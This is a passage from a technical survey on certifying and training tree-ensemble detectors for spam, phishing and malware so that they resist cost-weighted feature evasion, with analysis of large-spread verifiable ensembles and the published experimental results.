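where w_j is the price of raising feature j by one unit and w′_j the price of lowering it. The solver still finds an exact minimum, because the expression remains linear. An infinite price rules a change out.

The cost per unit of each change is inversely proportional to how far the box lets the feature move in that direction, so the attacker knows which changes were treated as low-cost in training. For the three-tree ensemble, raising x1 costs 1/0.30 per unit, or about 3.3, and lowering x2 costs 1/0.20, or 5. Lowering x1 has infinite cost. The lowest-cost evasion raises x1 by just over 0.10 and lowers x2 by 0.30, for a total of about 0.33 + 1.50 = 1.83.

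With these prices, using all the room on one feature costs exactly 1. Any change with a total cost of 1 or less therefore stays inside the box, so a sample certified on the box has a minimal evasion cost above 1. But a minimal evasion cost above 1 does not guarantee that a sample can be certified, because an evasion that uses 90% of the room on each of two features costs 1.8 and still lies inside the box. A high average evasion cost is therefore not a certificate for the box, and a defender who wants one has to run a verifier on the box.

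Chen and colleagues used this objective to test detectors of spam links on Twitter, for which they had ranked 25 features by cost.

### Whether a box can replace a total budget

Chen and colleagues write that their constraints are as expressive as Treant's rules. Equal ranges on every feature can represent an attacker with an L-infinity budget but not one with an L1 budget, although they argue that such ranges can represent both. An L1 attacker shares one budget among the features, whereas the ranges limit each feature separately.

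The rules for adding imports and padding sections show the difference. With a budget of 6 units, the attacker can raise x1 to 0.45 or lower x2 to 0.50, but not both. Any box that includes both changes also includes the corner (0.45, 0.50), where the ensemble classifies the file as benign. Treant's description correctly treats the file as robust, and no box can do so while covering every change within the budget. Conditional constraints do not help, since they still give each training point a single box. Chen and colleagues leave a total budget for each cost category to future work.

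Treant's rules and the conditional constraints can each describe attackers that the other cannot. To train Treant against a plain L-infinity box, Vos and Verwer had to modify it so that the attacker could use each rule only once per feature. The unmodified version gave poor results in their preliminary tests because an attacker could use the whole budget to move one feature several times. A rule's precondition also concerns only the feature that the rule changes, so it cannot depend on the model's score, whereas the conditional constraints can.

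A defender can still use a box safely by making it large enough to contain every change the budget allows, because a certificate for that box also holds against the budgeted attacker. But certification may fail for many files that are in fact robust, and training on the box may reduce accuracy for no benefit. The gap between what the box allows and what the budget allows widens with the number of features. If the budget lets an attacker change any three of 1,000 features, the box has to let all 1,000 change at once.

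To verify an ensemble against a total budget, a defender can add the weighted cost to the MILP as a constraint. Training against such a budget is harder. *Learning Optimal Classification Trees Robust to Distribution Shifts* (2023) includes both costs and a total budget in a mixed-integer program that chooses a whole tree at once. The method is meant for data that change after training, and it calibrates the costs with statistical tests. When the shift was known, worst-case accuracy rose by up to 12.48% over a non-robust tree. Because the method produces single trees, it does not solve the problem for large boosted detectors.

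### Where the prices come from

Both approaches require someone to estimate the attacker's costs. *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues, 2026) bases its estimates on time. A change that a phisher can make within a day, such as installing a free certificate, costs 1 unit per step, while one that takes weeks, such as building up a site's traffic, costs 4. The paper applies these costs to a public dataset of 11,055 websites with 30 features, each of which marks a site as suspicious, neutral or legitimate in some respect. The attacker can only move features towards "legitimate".

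The median minimum evasion cost was 2 units for logistic regression, a random forest and two kinds of boosted trees, which is enough to change one low-cost feature from suspicious to legitimate. More than 80% of the changes affected three features. Allagan and colleagues conclude that the costs of changing features limit robustness more than the choice of model does. They prove that if at least half of the detected sites can evade detection with a single change at the lowest cost, the median evasion cost cannot exceed the cost of that change.

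The proof is sound, but its condition depends on the model as well as on the attacker's costs. A model that never relied on a single low-cost feature would not meet it. None of the four models was trained against evasion, so the study shows that ordinary models share this weakness, but not that cost-aware training would fail to remove it.

The cost of an evasion also doesn't reflect what the attacker gains from it. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (2022) examines attackers who value some evasions more than others and will spend more on the profitable ones. On three datasets, it found that training against a fixed cost limit was in some cases a poor defence against such attackers. Training that took the attacker's gains into account also protected against attackers with a fixed limit.

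## Training ensembles that are easy to verify

Robust training increases r*, but it does not make r* easy to compute. Exact verification is NP-complete for tree ensembles in general. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2023) identifies a restricted kind of ensemble that can be verified exactly in polynomial time for every sample. The restriction limits where the trees may place their thresholds.

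### The large-spread condition

An ensemble is large-spread for a budget k if thresholds on the same feature in different trees are always more than 2k apart:

|v − v′| > 2k whenever v and v′ are thresholds on the same feature in two different trees.

Thresholds within one tree may be as close together as training likes. Trees that share no features always meet the condition.

In the three-tree ensemble, only trees 1 and 2 share a feature. Their thresholds on x1 are 0.40 and 0.25, which are 0.15 apart, so the ensemble is large-spread for budgets below 0.075. With a budget of 0.05, an attacker who starts from the file at (0.30, 0.80) can lower x1 to 0.25 and switch tree 2 to −0.7, but cannot change the leaf in either other tree. The tree-by-tree bound and the exact minimum score are both 0.6.

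With a budget of 0.08 the condition fails, and the tree-by-tree bound can be too low. For a file at (0.325, 0.80), the attacker can lower x1 far enough to switch tree 2 or raise it far enough to switch tree 1, but not both. The bound counts both switches and gives −0.6, although the lowest score the attacker can reach is 0.6.

Changing a feature affects a tree only if its value crosses one of that tree's thresholds, so the threshold must lie within k of the original value. If changing the same feature could affect two trees, both would have a threshold within k of that value, and the two thresholds would be at most 2k apart. The large-spread condition rules this out, so changing any one feature of a given file can affect at most one tree.

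An attacker who has found the smallest change that misleads each of several trees can apply all of these changes together, because they alter different features and none affects the path through another tree. Conversely, any attack on the whole ensemble can be split by feature into separate attacks on individual trees. Combining the per-tree results therefore finds every possible evasion and no impossible ones, as long as the combined change stays within the budget.

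The condition is much stricter for L0 distance, because an L0 attacker can set a feature to any value and cross every threshold on it. Calzavara and colleagues measure the gap between thresholds in the attacker's own distance, and any two different thresholds are only 1 apart in L0. If the budget k is at least one feature, the gap cannot exceed 2k, so no two trees may share a feature.

### Verifying a majority vote

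The 2023 method applies to forests in which each tree votes for a class and the majority wins. With m trees, where m is odd, an attacker has to mislead (m + 1)/2 of them. The verifier first checks that the forest classifies the sample correctly.

1. For each tree, it finds the nearest leaf with the wrong label and records the size of the change needed to reach it, if this is within the budget.
2. If fewer than (m + 1)/2 trees have such a leaf, the sample is robust.
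3. Otherwise, it takes the (m + 1)/2 smallest changes and computes the size of their combination. The sample is robust if this exceeds the budget.

Because the changes affect different features, the verifier can compute the combined size from the individual sizes alone. It adds them for L0 and L1, takes the square root of the sum of squares for L2, and takes the largest for L-infinity. The same approach works for every other whole-number Lp distance.

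Suppose a forest has five trees. Misleading the first four takes changes of 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.06, and the attacker can't mislead the fifth. The attacker needs to mislead three trees and has a budget of 0.07. The three smallest changes combine to 0.09 in L1 distance, so the sample is robust if the budget is measured in L1. They combine to about 0.054 in L2 and 0.04 in L-infinity, so the attacker succeeds if the budget is measured in either of those.

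The procedure takes O(N + m log m) time, where N is the total number of nodes. Passing through every tree once takes O(N), and sorting the changes takes O(m log m). A forest of 101 trees with depth 6 has at most 12,827 nodes, so verifying a sample takes little more work than reading the model.

The guarantee holds only for budgets below half the smallest gap. The verifier can show that r* for the example file exceeds any budget below 0.075, but it cannot find the actual L-infinity distance of 0.30. For larger budgets, the L-infinity calculation still gives valid certificates, though it may reject robust samples. The L0, L1 and L2 calculations can give false certificates. For example, if two trees have the same threshold, one change of 0.05 may cause errors in both, but the verifier would count it twice and calculate that the attacker needs 0.10 in L1 distance.

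### Pruning a forest and moving its thresholds

Ordinary training does not produce large-spread forests. Calzavara and colleagues first considered training a large forest and keeping only trees that are compatible with each other. They proved that finding a compatible subset of a given size is NP-hard. Pruning alone also failed in practice, because no two trees in their ordinary forests were compatible. The trees reused a few important features, often with identical thresholds.

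Their training algorithm therefore moves thresholds as well. It trains a random forest with two to six times as many trees as needed and keeps one tree at random. It then repeatedly picks the tree that conflicts with the kept trees on the fewest features. Wherever two thresholds are too close, it lowers the smaller and raises the larger by the same random amount, between 0.5 and 1.5 times the budget. These moves can create new conflicts, so it repeats them for up to a fixed number of rounds and discards the new tree if conflicts remain.

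The repair separates thresholds without checking how the training points move between leaves. Suppose a defender wants to make the three-tree ensemble large-spread for a budget of 0.10. Moving each x1 threshold by 0.06, to 0.19 and 0.46, separates them enough. The file at (0.30, 0.80) is then classified more robustly, since its lowest score within that budget rises from 0.1 to 1.3. But the score of a file at (0.42, 0.30) rises from −0.3 to 0.9, which creates a false alarm if the file is benign.

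For larger forests, the algorithm can also divide the features into groups, train a smaller large-spread forest on each group and merge these forests. Trees from different groups share no features, so they cannot conflict. Each tree uses only its own group's features, which can reduce accuracy.

Training time grows with the cube of the number of trees and the square of the number of nodes per tree. Doubling the number of trees can multiply the work by eight, and adding one level of depth can multiply it by four. In the experiments, training 75 trees on two handwritten digits took 28 seconds at the largest budget, and training 101 trees took 137 seconds. The slowest model to train, for web spam, took about half an hour.

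### Extending the method to boosted trees

The three-tree ensemble adds up scores, so the majority-vote method does not apply to it. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles*, a 2024 preprint by Calzavara and colleagues, extends the idea to such ensembles. Each feature still influences at most one tree, but the trees no longer have equal votes. Some leaves are close but barely lower the score, while others are farther away but lower it a lot.

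The attacker's best strategy is the solution to

maximise the total drop in the score, with at most one new leaf per tree and a combined change no larger than k.

The sample is robust if its score stays positive after the largest possible drop. This is easy to check for L-infinity, because changing one feature doesn't limit how much the others can change. The attacker can therefore take the worst reachable leaf in every tree at once, so the tree-by-tree bound is exact. Computing it takes time proportional to the number of nodes.

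Under other distances, the attacker has to choose which trees to attack. Suppose a file scores 0.9 and the attacker has an L1 budget of 0.10. Lowering tree A's output by 0.7 uses 0.06 of the budget, and lowering the output of tree B or tree C by 0.5 uses 0.05 each. Attacking A gives the largest drop per unit of budget but leaves too little to attack B or C, so the score falls only to 0.2. Attacking B and C instead lowers it to −0.1.

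This is a version of the knapsack problem in which the attacker can take at most one item from each tree. The verifier solves it with a table that has one row per tree and one column per unit of budget. Each entry stores the largest drop achievable with the trees up to that row and that much budget. L0 distance is already a whole number of features, but the verifier has to convert L1 and L2 distances from decimals to whole numbers, and each extra decimal place makes the table larger. Rounding distances down and the budget up lets it use fewer places without missing any evasions, though it may then reject some robust samples.

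Calzavara and colleagues prove that the L1 problem is NP-hard by a reduction from subset sum with a target G. Each number s in the list becomes a tree with a single test on its own feature. Switching that tree's output requires changing the feature by slightly less than s and moves the score by exactly s. The attacker can change the features by at most G in total and must move the score by at least G, which is possible only if the chosen numbers sum to exactly G. A similar construction covers L2 and the other Lp distances where p is a whole number.

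They also claim NP-hardness for L0, but that part of the proof looks incomplete. It represents each number s by a chain of s features, so a 30-digit number would need a tree with about 10^30 nodes, and subset sum is hard only when the numbers are very large. The knapsack table for L0 also needs at most about one column per feature, so the verifier runs in time polynomial in the size of the ensemble. L0 verification is therefore probably easy for these ensembles in theory as well as in practice.

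| Distance | Large-spread majority vote | Large-spread boosted trees |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | Polynomial | Linear |
| L0 | Polynomial | Claimed NP-hard, but apparently polynomial |
| L1, L2 and other whole-number Lp | Polynomial | NP-hard; fast at limited precision |

Training boosted ensembles is simpler than training forests. A modified version of LightGBM records every threshold it uses, and later trees cannot use thresholds on the same feature within 2k of a recorded one. With a budget of k = 0.10, once tree 1 has used 0.40 on x1, tree 2 cannot use 0.25. Later trees can compensate for the excluded thresholds because boosting fits each new tree to the remaining errors. Training may stop early if no useful thresholds are left.

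### Accuracy and robustness on images

Calzavara and colleagues tested the 2023 forests on handwritten 2s and 6s from MNIST and on T-shirts and dresses from Fashion-MNIST. The table shows results for forests of 101 trees of depth 6, with changes to the images measured in L-infinity distance. The researchers verified the ordinary forests with Silva, the tool based on abstract interpretation, allowing one second per image. Where Silva timed out on some images, the table gives a range whose lower end is the verified accuracy.

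| Dataset | Budget | Accuracy: ordinary | Accuracy: large-spread | Robust: ordinary | Robust: large-spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.005 | 96% | 96% | 91% | 93% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.010 | 96% | 94% | 79% | 91% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.015 | 96% | 92% | 50–52% | 89% |
| MNIST | 0.005 | 99% | 99% | 94% | 97% |
| MNIST | 0.010 | 99% | 99% | 75–79% | 97% |
| MNIST | 0.015 | 99% | 99% | 62–72% | 94% |

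The large-spread forests were more robust in every row, and the gaps are too wide for timeouts to explain. Although the training algorithm does not optimize for robustness, Calzavara and colleagues attribute the gain to the distance between thresholds, which makes it harder for one attack to mislead many trees. Accuracy did not change on MNIST but fell by 4 percentage points on Fashion-MNIST at the largest budget.

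Boosting removed most of that loss. With 101 trees and a budget of 0.015, the large-spread boosted model was 97% accurate on Fashion-MNIST, compared with 92% for the large-spread forest. Its verified accuracy was slightly lower (88% versus 89%). On MNIST, boosting raised verified accuracy from 94% to 99%.

Calzavara and colleagues also compared ordinary and large-spread boosted trees, tuning each for accuracy alone. The next table shows the largest budget for each distance. They verified the ordinary models with Silva for L-infinity and with the MILP for L0 and L1, allowing ten seconds per image.

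| Dataset | Distance and budget | Accuracy: ordinary | Accuracy: large-spread | Robust: ordinary | Robust: large-spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | L-infinity, 0.015 | 97% | 97% | 47–89% | 88% |
| Fashion-MNIST | L0, 3 pixels | 97% | 96% | 86% | 85% |
| Fashion-MNIST | L1, 0.15 | 97% | 96% | 72% | 66% |
| MNIST | L-infinity, 0.03 | 99% | 99% | 75–95% | 97% |
| MNIST | L0, 3 pixels | 99% | 99% | 23–65% | 96% |
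| MNIST | L1, 0.15 | 99% | 99% | 80–88% | 84% |

The evidence that large-spread models are more robust is weaker here. Only two of the six are certainly more robust than their ordinary counterparts, and two on Fashion-MNIST are less robust. Calzavara and colleagues note that large-spread models do worse where they are much smaller than the ordinary ones. In the first row, the ordinary model may be as robust as the large-spread one, but the solver could prove it robust on only 47% of the images.

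The largest gain is against an attacker who changes three MNIST pixels. Trees in that model cannot share a pixel, so the attacker can affect at most three of them. In an ordinary model, many trees may depend on the same pixel, so the same attacker can affect more than three.

### Verification time and memory

For the 101-tree MNIST forests at a budget of 0.015, Calzavara and colleagues gave each verifier up to 60 seconds and 64 GB of memory per image. They used Silva to check the ordinary forest and their own tool, CARVE, to check the large-spread one.

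| Tool and model | Total time | Peak memory | Images left unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silva, ordinary forest | 14,448 s | 64 GB | 190 |
| CARVE, large-spread forest | 129 s | 0.03 GB | 0 |

The test set has about 4,200 images, so CARVE needed roughly 0.03 seconds per image. Even with ten minutes per image and 100 GB of memory, Silva left 168 images unsettled, and with only 4 GB it left 342.

Calzavara and colleagues timed the verifiers for boosted trees on 500 images and gave the ordinary and large-spread models the same number of trees and nodes. The tool for large-spread boosted trees is called CARVE-GBM.

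| Dataset | Distance and budget | Silva or MILP, ordinary model | CARVE-GBM, large-spread model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | L-infinity, 0.005 | 172 s | 12 s |
| Fashion-MNIST | L-infinity, 0.015 | 3,448 s | 4 s |
| Fashion-MNIST | L0, 3 pixels | 23 s | 1 s |
| Fashion-MNIST | L1, 0.15 | 39 s | 4 s |
| MNIST | L-infinity, 0.01 | 1 s | 13 s |
| MNIST | L-infinity, 0.03 | 3 s | 3 s |
| MNIST | L0, 3 pixels | 23 s | 1 s |
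| MNIST | L1, 0.15 | 46 s | 4 s |

On Fashion-MNIST, the restriction cuts verification time for L-infinity from almost an hour to four seconds for models of equal size. On MNIST, much of the speedup seems to come from the large-spread model being smaller. At a budget of 0.03, Silva could not settle 20% of the images for the tuned ordinary model with ten seconds for each. When the ordinary model was as small as the large-spread one, Silva needed three seconds for all 500 images. A defender with similar data could try a smaller ordinary ensemble before a large-spread one.

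The speed advantage grows with the number of trees. In a separate test on Fashion-MNIST with up to 32 leaves per tree, CARVE-GBM was about 10 times as fast as the other verifiers for the smallest ensembles and more than 400 times as fast for the largest, which had 125 trees. The other tools had a limit of 30 seconds per image, so the true ratio may be higher.

### Fewer thresholds for each feature

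The restriction becomes harder to satisfy as the budget grows, because fewer trees can use the same feature. If a feature runs from 0 to 1, at most 34 trees can test it at a budget of 0.015. The limit falls to 17 trees at 0.03, five at 0.10 and two at 0.30. Reaching these limits would require ideally spaced thresholds, but the useful thresholds often lie close together.

More trees make the problem worse. A forest of 101 trees with depth 6 can contain 6,363 tests, or about eight for each of the 784 pixels. That many can fit at a budget of 0.015 if they are spread evenly, but trees tend to test the most informative pixels. At that budget, the best forests Calzavara and colleagues found divided the pixels into four groups for MNIST and five for Fashion-MNIST. At the two smaller budgets, the best forests of the same size did not divide them.

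Yes-or-no features may be a particular problem for the boosted version. The training algorithm usually has only one useful threshold to choose from for such a feature, so once one tree uses the feature, later trees probably can't. The forest algorithm can avoid this by moving thresholds, since any value between 0 and 1 splits the data the same way.

The budgets in these experiments are also small compared with those in robust training. The large-spread model had a verified accuracy of 97% on the two digits at a budget of 0.03, and Andriushchenko and Hein's loss-bound model had a similar verified accuracy at ten times that budget. Since the tree-by-tree bound was also nearly exact for their robust models, training on the loss bound may give defenders most of the benefit of fast verification without a hard limit on thresholds.

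Calzavara and colleagues suggest combining large-spread training with robust training, but do not test this. The two may conflict at large budgets, because the loss-bound digit model placed almost all its thresholds between 0.3 and 0.7. A large-spread ensemble for the same budget of 0.3 needs gaps of more than 0.6 between different trees' thresholds on the same pixel, so for each pixel only one tree could place a threshold in that range.

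The paper on boosted ensembles appeared at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2025, and independent evidence is still lacking. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, from the same year, covers eight methods, but not large-spread ensembles. Ahmad and colleagues worked on faster solvers for ordinary ensembles instead of restricting the model.

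## What was certified on spam and malware features

Most exact results so far concern images of digits and clothing. On security data, researchers have computed exact robustness figures for web spam, spam links on Twitter and a small malware collection. These figures apply to feature vectors, so their meaning for a spammer or malware author depends on what each feature measures and on the scale of its values.

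### Web spam: exact distances and a misleading attack

Chen and colleagues tested their multi-level bound on a public web-spam dataset, among other datasets. It has 254 features scaled from 0 to 1, with 300,000 training samples and 50,000 test samples. They trained two boosted ensembles of 100 trees with depth 8, one normally and one with the four-case split criterion and a budget of 0.05. The table gives average L-infinity distances over 500 samples and the time per sample.

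| Method | Result | Ordinary model | Robust model | Time, ordinary | Time, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MILP | Exact r* | 0.00076 | 0.015 | 47.2 s | 83.7 s |
| Multi-level bound | Lower bound | 0.0005 | 0.011 | 0.40 s | 0.35 s |
| Linear relaxation | Lower bound | 0.0002 | 0.0024 | 39.7 s | 60.4 s |
| Attack that sees only predicted labels | Upper bound | 0.027 | 0.048 | 5.8 s | 5.0 s |

Robust training made the average r* about 20 times as large. The attack alone would suggest that robustness less than doubled, because its distance is about 35 times too high for the ordinary model but only about three times too high for the robust one. The multi-level bound gives a 22-fold increase, close to the true one, in less than a tenth of the attack's time. Dynamic programming adds almost nothing here, raising the ordinary model's bound from 0.0005 to 0.00051 while taking eight times as long.

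Not all attacks perform this poorly. On an ordinary web-spam model, the leaf-tuple attack of Zhang and colleagues found evasions only 25% farther away than the minimum distance. But without exact values, an evaluator can't tell whether an attack's upper bound is close to that minimum.

The robust model's average r* of 0.015 is also well below the budget of 0.05 used in its training. Because r* cannot be negative, this average means that at most about 30% of the samples can have an r* of 0.05 or more. Accuracy fell from 99.2% to 98.3%, so the error rate roughly doubled. Chen and colleagues do not report how many of the additional errors were false alarms. The two models have the same number of trees and maximum depth, so model size does not explain the gain in robustness.

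### Spam links on Twitter

Chen and colleagues at Columbia University tested their cost boxes on links that spammers post on Twitter. Such a link usually leads through a chain of redirects to a landing page with malware, a scam or a phishing form. The data, which Kwon, Baig and Akoglu published in 2017, contain 186,526 malicious and 236,146 benign tweets. Chen and colleagues trained on a random 70% of the tweets and tested on the rest. A random split can put links from one spam campaign in both sets, and several features describe the whole network of chains that a link belongs to. Accuracy on a new campaign may therefore be lower than the test results suggest.

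They computed 25 features in four families and judged how costly each would be for a spammer to lower or raise.

| Family | What the features measure | Cost to lower | Cost to raise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared resources (8 features) | Reuse of redirectors, servers and landing pages | 4 low, 3 medium, 1 high | All negligible |
| Heterogeneity (6) | Distance travelled by the chain, and its numbers of continents, countries, IP addresses and domains | 3 low, 2 medium, 1 high | All negligible |
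| Flexibility (7) | Chain length, numbers of initial and landing links, IP addresses per link | All low | 6 negligible, 1 high |
| User account (4) | Mentions, hashtags, number of tweets, share of posts with a link | All negligible | 3 low, 1 medium |

The ratings follow from how spammers work. Spammers reuse servers to save money, so lowering a reuse feature means renting more servers. Landing-page servers are the most expensive, and spammers usually place them with "bulletproof" hosting companies that tolerate malicious content. Two of the three high-cost changes, lowering the number of domains per landing-page address and raising the number of addresses per landing page, would require more of these servers.

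The third high-cost change is shortening the geographical distance that a chain covers. Spammers often use compromised machines, which can be anywhere in the world, while benign chains mostly stay within one or two countries. To imitate a benign chain, a spammer has to pay for machines that are close together. Account features have the opposite pattern, because anyone can tweet less, but a simple filter can easily detect an account that tweets far more than others.

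Chen and colleagues turned these ratings into 19 cost models, M1 to M19, each with its own box of allowed changes. M2, for example, allows a change of up to 0.12 if its cost is rated negligible, 0.06 if low, 0.03 if medium and 0 if high. Under M2, a spammer can lower the tweet count by up to 0.12 but raise it by only 0.03, and cannot shorten the geographical distance at all.

They trained one boosted ensemble for each cost model, using their greedy search for the worst split. For comparison, they trained an ordinary ensemble and three others, called C1, C2 and C3, using the four-case method with uniform budgets of 0.03, 0.05 and 0.10. They then used the MILP to find the lowest-cost evasions of all 23 ensembles.

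### Evasion cost and detection rate

The table shows nine of the models. The first evasion cost assigns 1, 2 and 4 per unit to negligible-, low- and medium-cost changes and rules out high-cost ones. The second assigns 1 to negligible-cost changes, 2 to low-cost changes, and 3 to both medium- and high-cost changes.

| Model | Room for negligible / low / medium / high-cost changes | Accuracy | False positives | Spam caught at 1% false positives | Evasion cost, high-cost changes ruled out | Evasion cost, high-cost changes allowed |
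|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 99.38% | 0.89% | 99.7% | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| C1 | 0.03 for all | 96.59% | 5.49% | 81.8% | 0.080 | 0.070 |
| C2 | 0.05 for all | 94.51% | 7.27% | 79.1% | 0.133 | 0.109 |
| C3 | 0.10 for all | 91.89% | 11.96% | 69.3% | 0.156 | 0.133 |
| M1 | 0.08 / 0.04 / 0.02 / 0 | 98.24% | 2.05% | 96.1% | 0.099 | 0.051 |
| M2 | 0.12 / 0.06 / 0.03 / 0 | 96.54% | 4.09% | 79.5% | 0.106 | 0.078 |
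| M6 | 0.09 / 0.06 / 0.03 / 0.03 | 97.82% | 2.65% | 91.6% | 0.104 | 0.090 |
| M10 | 0.04 / 0.04 / 0.02 / 0 | 98.51% | 1.84% | 97.2% | 0.087 | 0.041 |
| M13 | 0.16 / 0.16 / 0.08 / 0 | 94.54% | 5.91% | 77.5% | 0.109 | 0.090 |

A spammer can evade the ordinary model at an average cost of 0.010, equivalent to moving one negligible-cost feature by 1% of its largest value. Against M2 the average cost is 0.106, a 10.6-fold increase that Chen and colleagues present as their main result. Accuracy falls from 99.38% to 96.54%, and the false-positive rate rises from 0.89% to 4.09%. Of the 71,070 benign test tweets, M2 flags about 2,900 as spam, compared with about 630 for the ordinary model.

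M1 looks like a better choice than M2 because it has half the false positives and its evasion cost is only 7% lower. The difference is larger at a threshold that flags 1% of benign tweets, where M2 misses about 11,400 of the 55,732 malicious test tweets, M1 about 2,200, and the ordinary model about 145. Evasion cost is zero for a spammer whose link the detector already misses.

Chen and colleagues also measured the evasion costs at a different threshold. They flag a link when the model's confidence exceeds 0.5, which gives M2 its false-positive rate of 4.09%. Lowering that rate to 1% requires a higher threshold, which brings every malicious link closer to being classified as benign. The ordinary model already has a false-positive rate below 1% and needs no such adjustment. At equal false-positive rates, M2's advantage over the ordinary model must therefore be smaller than 10.6 times, but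 they did not measure how much smaller.

M6 is the clearest success of cost-aware training. It is more accurate than C1, has half as many false positives, and costs more to evade under all four sets of costs in the study. It also has larger L1 and L2 evasion distances. C1 does better only in the share of spam caught at a 10% false positive rate, 99.99% against 99.68%. The two models have the same number of trees and the same maximum depth, but M6 uses both the greedy search and the cost box, so the comparison can't separate the effects of these two changes.

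C2 and C3 cost more to evade than any of the 19 cost-aware models at every set of prices, and evading them also takes larger changes in L1 and L2 distance. C3 has a 12% false-positive rate, which would make it hard to use. C2 is closer to a fair competitor, with almost exactly the same accuracy as M13. It costs 22% more to evade than M13 when high-cost changes are ruled out, but its false-positive rate is 7.27%, compared with 5.91% for M13. Cost boxes seem to help most when the defender can accept only a small loss of accuracy.

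The comparison with the ordinary model is also weak because the models differ in size. The ordinary model has 30 trees of depth 8, while all the robust ones have 150 trees of depth up to 24. Some of the 10.6-fold increase could come from this difference. The increase could also understate the effect of robust training, since Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos found that deeper ordinary forests were usually easier to evade on larger datasets. Settling this would have required a comparison with an ordinary model of 150 deep trees.

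### When the expert's prices are wrong

The last column of the table tests the cost ratings. M1, M2, M10 and M13 were trained on the assumption that high-cost features never change, which would make those features safe to rely on. If a spammer can change them at a cost of 3, M1's evasion cost drops by 48% and M10's by 53%. Lowering the cost of medium-cost changes from 4 to 3 can explain a drop of at most 25%. Most of the remainder must come from the features that were treated as fixed.

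M6 allows high-cost changes of up to 0.03 in training and loses only 13%. A defender who is unsure of the ratings could therefore allow small changes to every feature in training, even those that seem too hard to change. This caution does little harm when the ratings are right, since M6's cost of 0.104 is close to M2's 0.106.

The costs for M6 and its family are also slightly inconsistent. They are supposed to be inversely proportional to the room allowed for change, so room in the ratio 3 : 2 : 1 implies costs of 1, 1.5 and 3, but Chen and colleagues assign 2 to low-cost changes. Comparisons between models are still valid because the same costs apply to every model.

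### Larger boxes and lower costs

Among the 19 models, a larger training box, which represents a stronger attacker, did not consistently produce a higher evasion cost. The next table groups the models by the proportions of their boxes and lists each group's evasion costs in order of box size, calculated with that group's own cost weights.

| Models | Proportions of the box, negligible to high | Room for negligible-cost changes | Average evasion cost |
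|---|---|---|---|
| M1 to M5 | 4 : 2 : 1 : 0 | 0.08, 0.12, 0.20, 0.28, 0.32 | 0.099, 0.106, 0.064, 0.043, 0.034 |
| M6 to M9 | 3 : 2 : 1 : 1 | 0.09, 0.15, 0.24, 0.30 | 0.090, 0.072, 0.057, 0.044 |
| M10 to M15 | 2 : 2 : 1 : 0 | 0.04, 0.06, 0.10, 0.16, 0.20, 0.28 | 0.052, 0.026, 0.049, 0.075, 0.043, 0.048 |
| M16 to M19 | 2 : 1 : 1 : 0 | 0.06, 0.10, 0.16, 0.20 | 0.028, 0.049, 0.051, 0.051 |

In the M6 group, enlarging the box lowers the evasion cost at every step, while in the M16 group the cost rises and then levels off. The declines may occur because a wide box puts almost every training point in the uncertain set of almost every threshold, so the worst-case gain hardly distinguishes good splits from bad ones.

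Evasion cost varies without a clear pattern across the M10 group. M11's is half that of either of its neighbours, although its box lies between theirs. This suggests that training is unstable and that small differences, such as the one between M2 and M6, may be due to chance. Choosing the model with the highest measured evasion cost also slightly overstates its robustness.

The last two columns put an upper limit on how often a model withstands the attacker it was trained for. Negligible-cost changes have a price of 1, and the other prices are high enough that any change with a total cost no larger than the room in the third column stays inside the box. For M5, that room is 0.32. Because the average evasion cost is only 0.034, at most 11% of the samples can cost more than 0.32 to evade, so an attacker can flip at least 89% of them without leaving the box. For M2, the same calculation shows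 that an attacker can flip at least 11%, and the true share is probably higher.

These averages are not verified accuracies, and a few very robust samples can raise them. Running the multi-level method on the boxes would show what share of links each model protects.

### Malware and web spam in large-spread forests

Calzavara and colleagues report verified accuracy for their large-spread forests on web spam and on REWEMA, a public malware dataset with 630 features and 6,271 samples, half of them malicious. They verified the ordinary forests with the verifier Silva, using a limit of one second per sample, and timeouts caused no visible uncertainty in these results. Each cell of the table gives accuracy without an attack, then verified accuracy for an L-infinity budget. The small forests have depth 4 and the large ones depth 6.

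| Dataset | Budget | 25 trees, ordinary | 25 trees, large-spread | 101 trees, ordinary | 101 trees, large-spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REWEMA | 0.005 | 88%, 85% | 88%, 87% | 98%, 88% | 89%, 89% |
| REWEMA | 0.010 | 88%, 83% | 88%, 87% | 98%, 86% | 89%, 88% |
| REWEMA | 0.015 | 88%, 83% | 88%, 85% | 98%, 78% | 88%, 88% |
| Web spam | 0.0002 | 90%, 83% | 90%, 87% | 94%, 88% | 91%, 90% |
| Web spam | 0.0004 | 90%, 80% | 89%, 86% | 94%, 85% | 89%, 86% |
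| Web spam | 0.0006 | 90%, 78% | 89%, 85% | 94%, 81% | 85%, 82% |

For the small forests, the large-spread condition raises verified accuracy by 2 to 7 percentage points and lowers ordinary accuracy by at most one point. The large forests lose much more ordinary accuracy. On REWEMA, going from 25 to 101 trees raises the ordinary forest's accuracy from 88% to 98% but barely improves the large-spread forest's. At the largest web-spam budget, the larger of the two large-spread forests has both lower verified accuracy and lower ordinary accuracy.

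Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how many files arrive with an optimal attack. Suppose a share q of all REWEMA files does, and that those files are as easy to flip as the rest. With a budget of 0.015, the ordinary 101-tree forest is correct on (98 − 20q)% of the files and the large-spread one on 88%, so the two are equal when q is one half. With a budget of 0.010, q would have to exceed 80% for the large-spread forest to be more accurate. Only malware authors have a reason to evade a detector, and half of this dataset is benign, so the ordinary forest makes fewer errors overall in most realistic cases. A defender might still prefer the large-spread forest because missed malware is worse than a false alarm, but Calzavara and colleagues do not report the two kinds of error separately, so the table is not enough to tell which forest would suit that defender.

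The web-spam budgets are also tiny. Calzavara and colleagues chose them because earlier work had found web-spam models so fragile that larger changes would leave no robustness to measure. The four-case boosted model is more encouraging, with 98.3% accuracy and an average certified radius of 0.011, which is 18 times the largest budget in the table (0.0006). The two results are not directly comparable, because an average does not show how many samples are certified at 0.0006, but large-spread training does not look like the better defence on this data.

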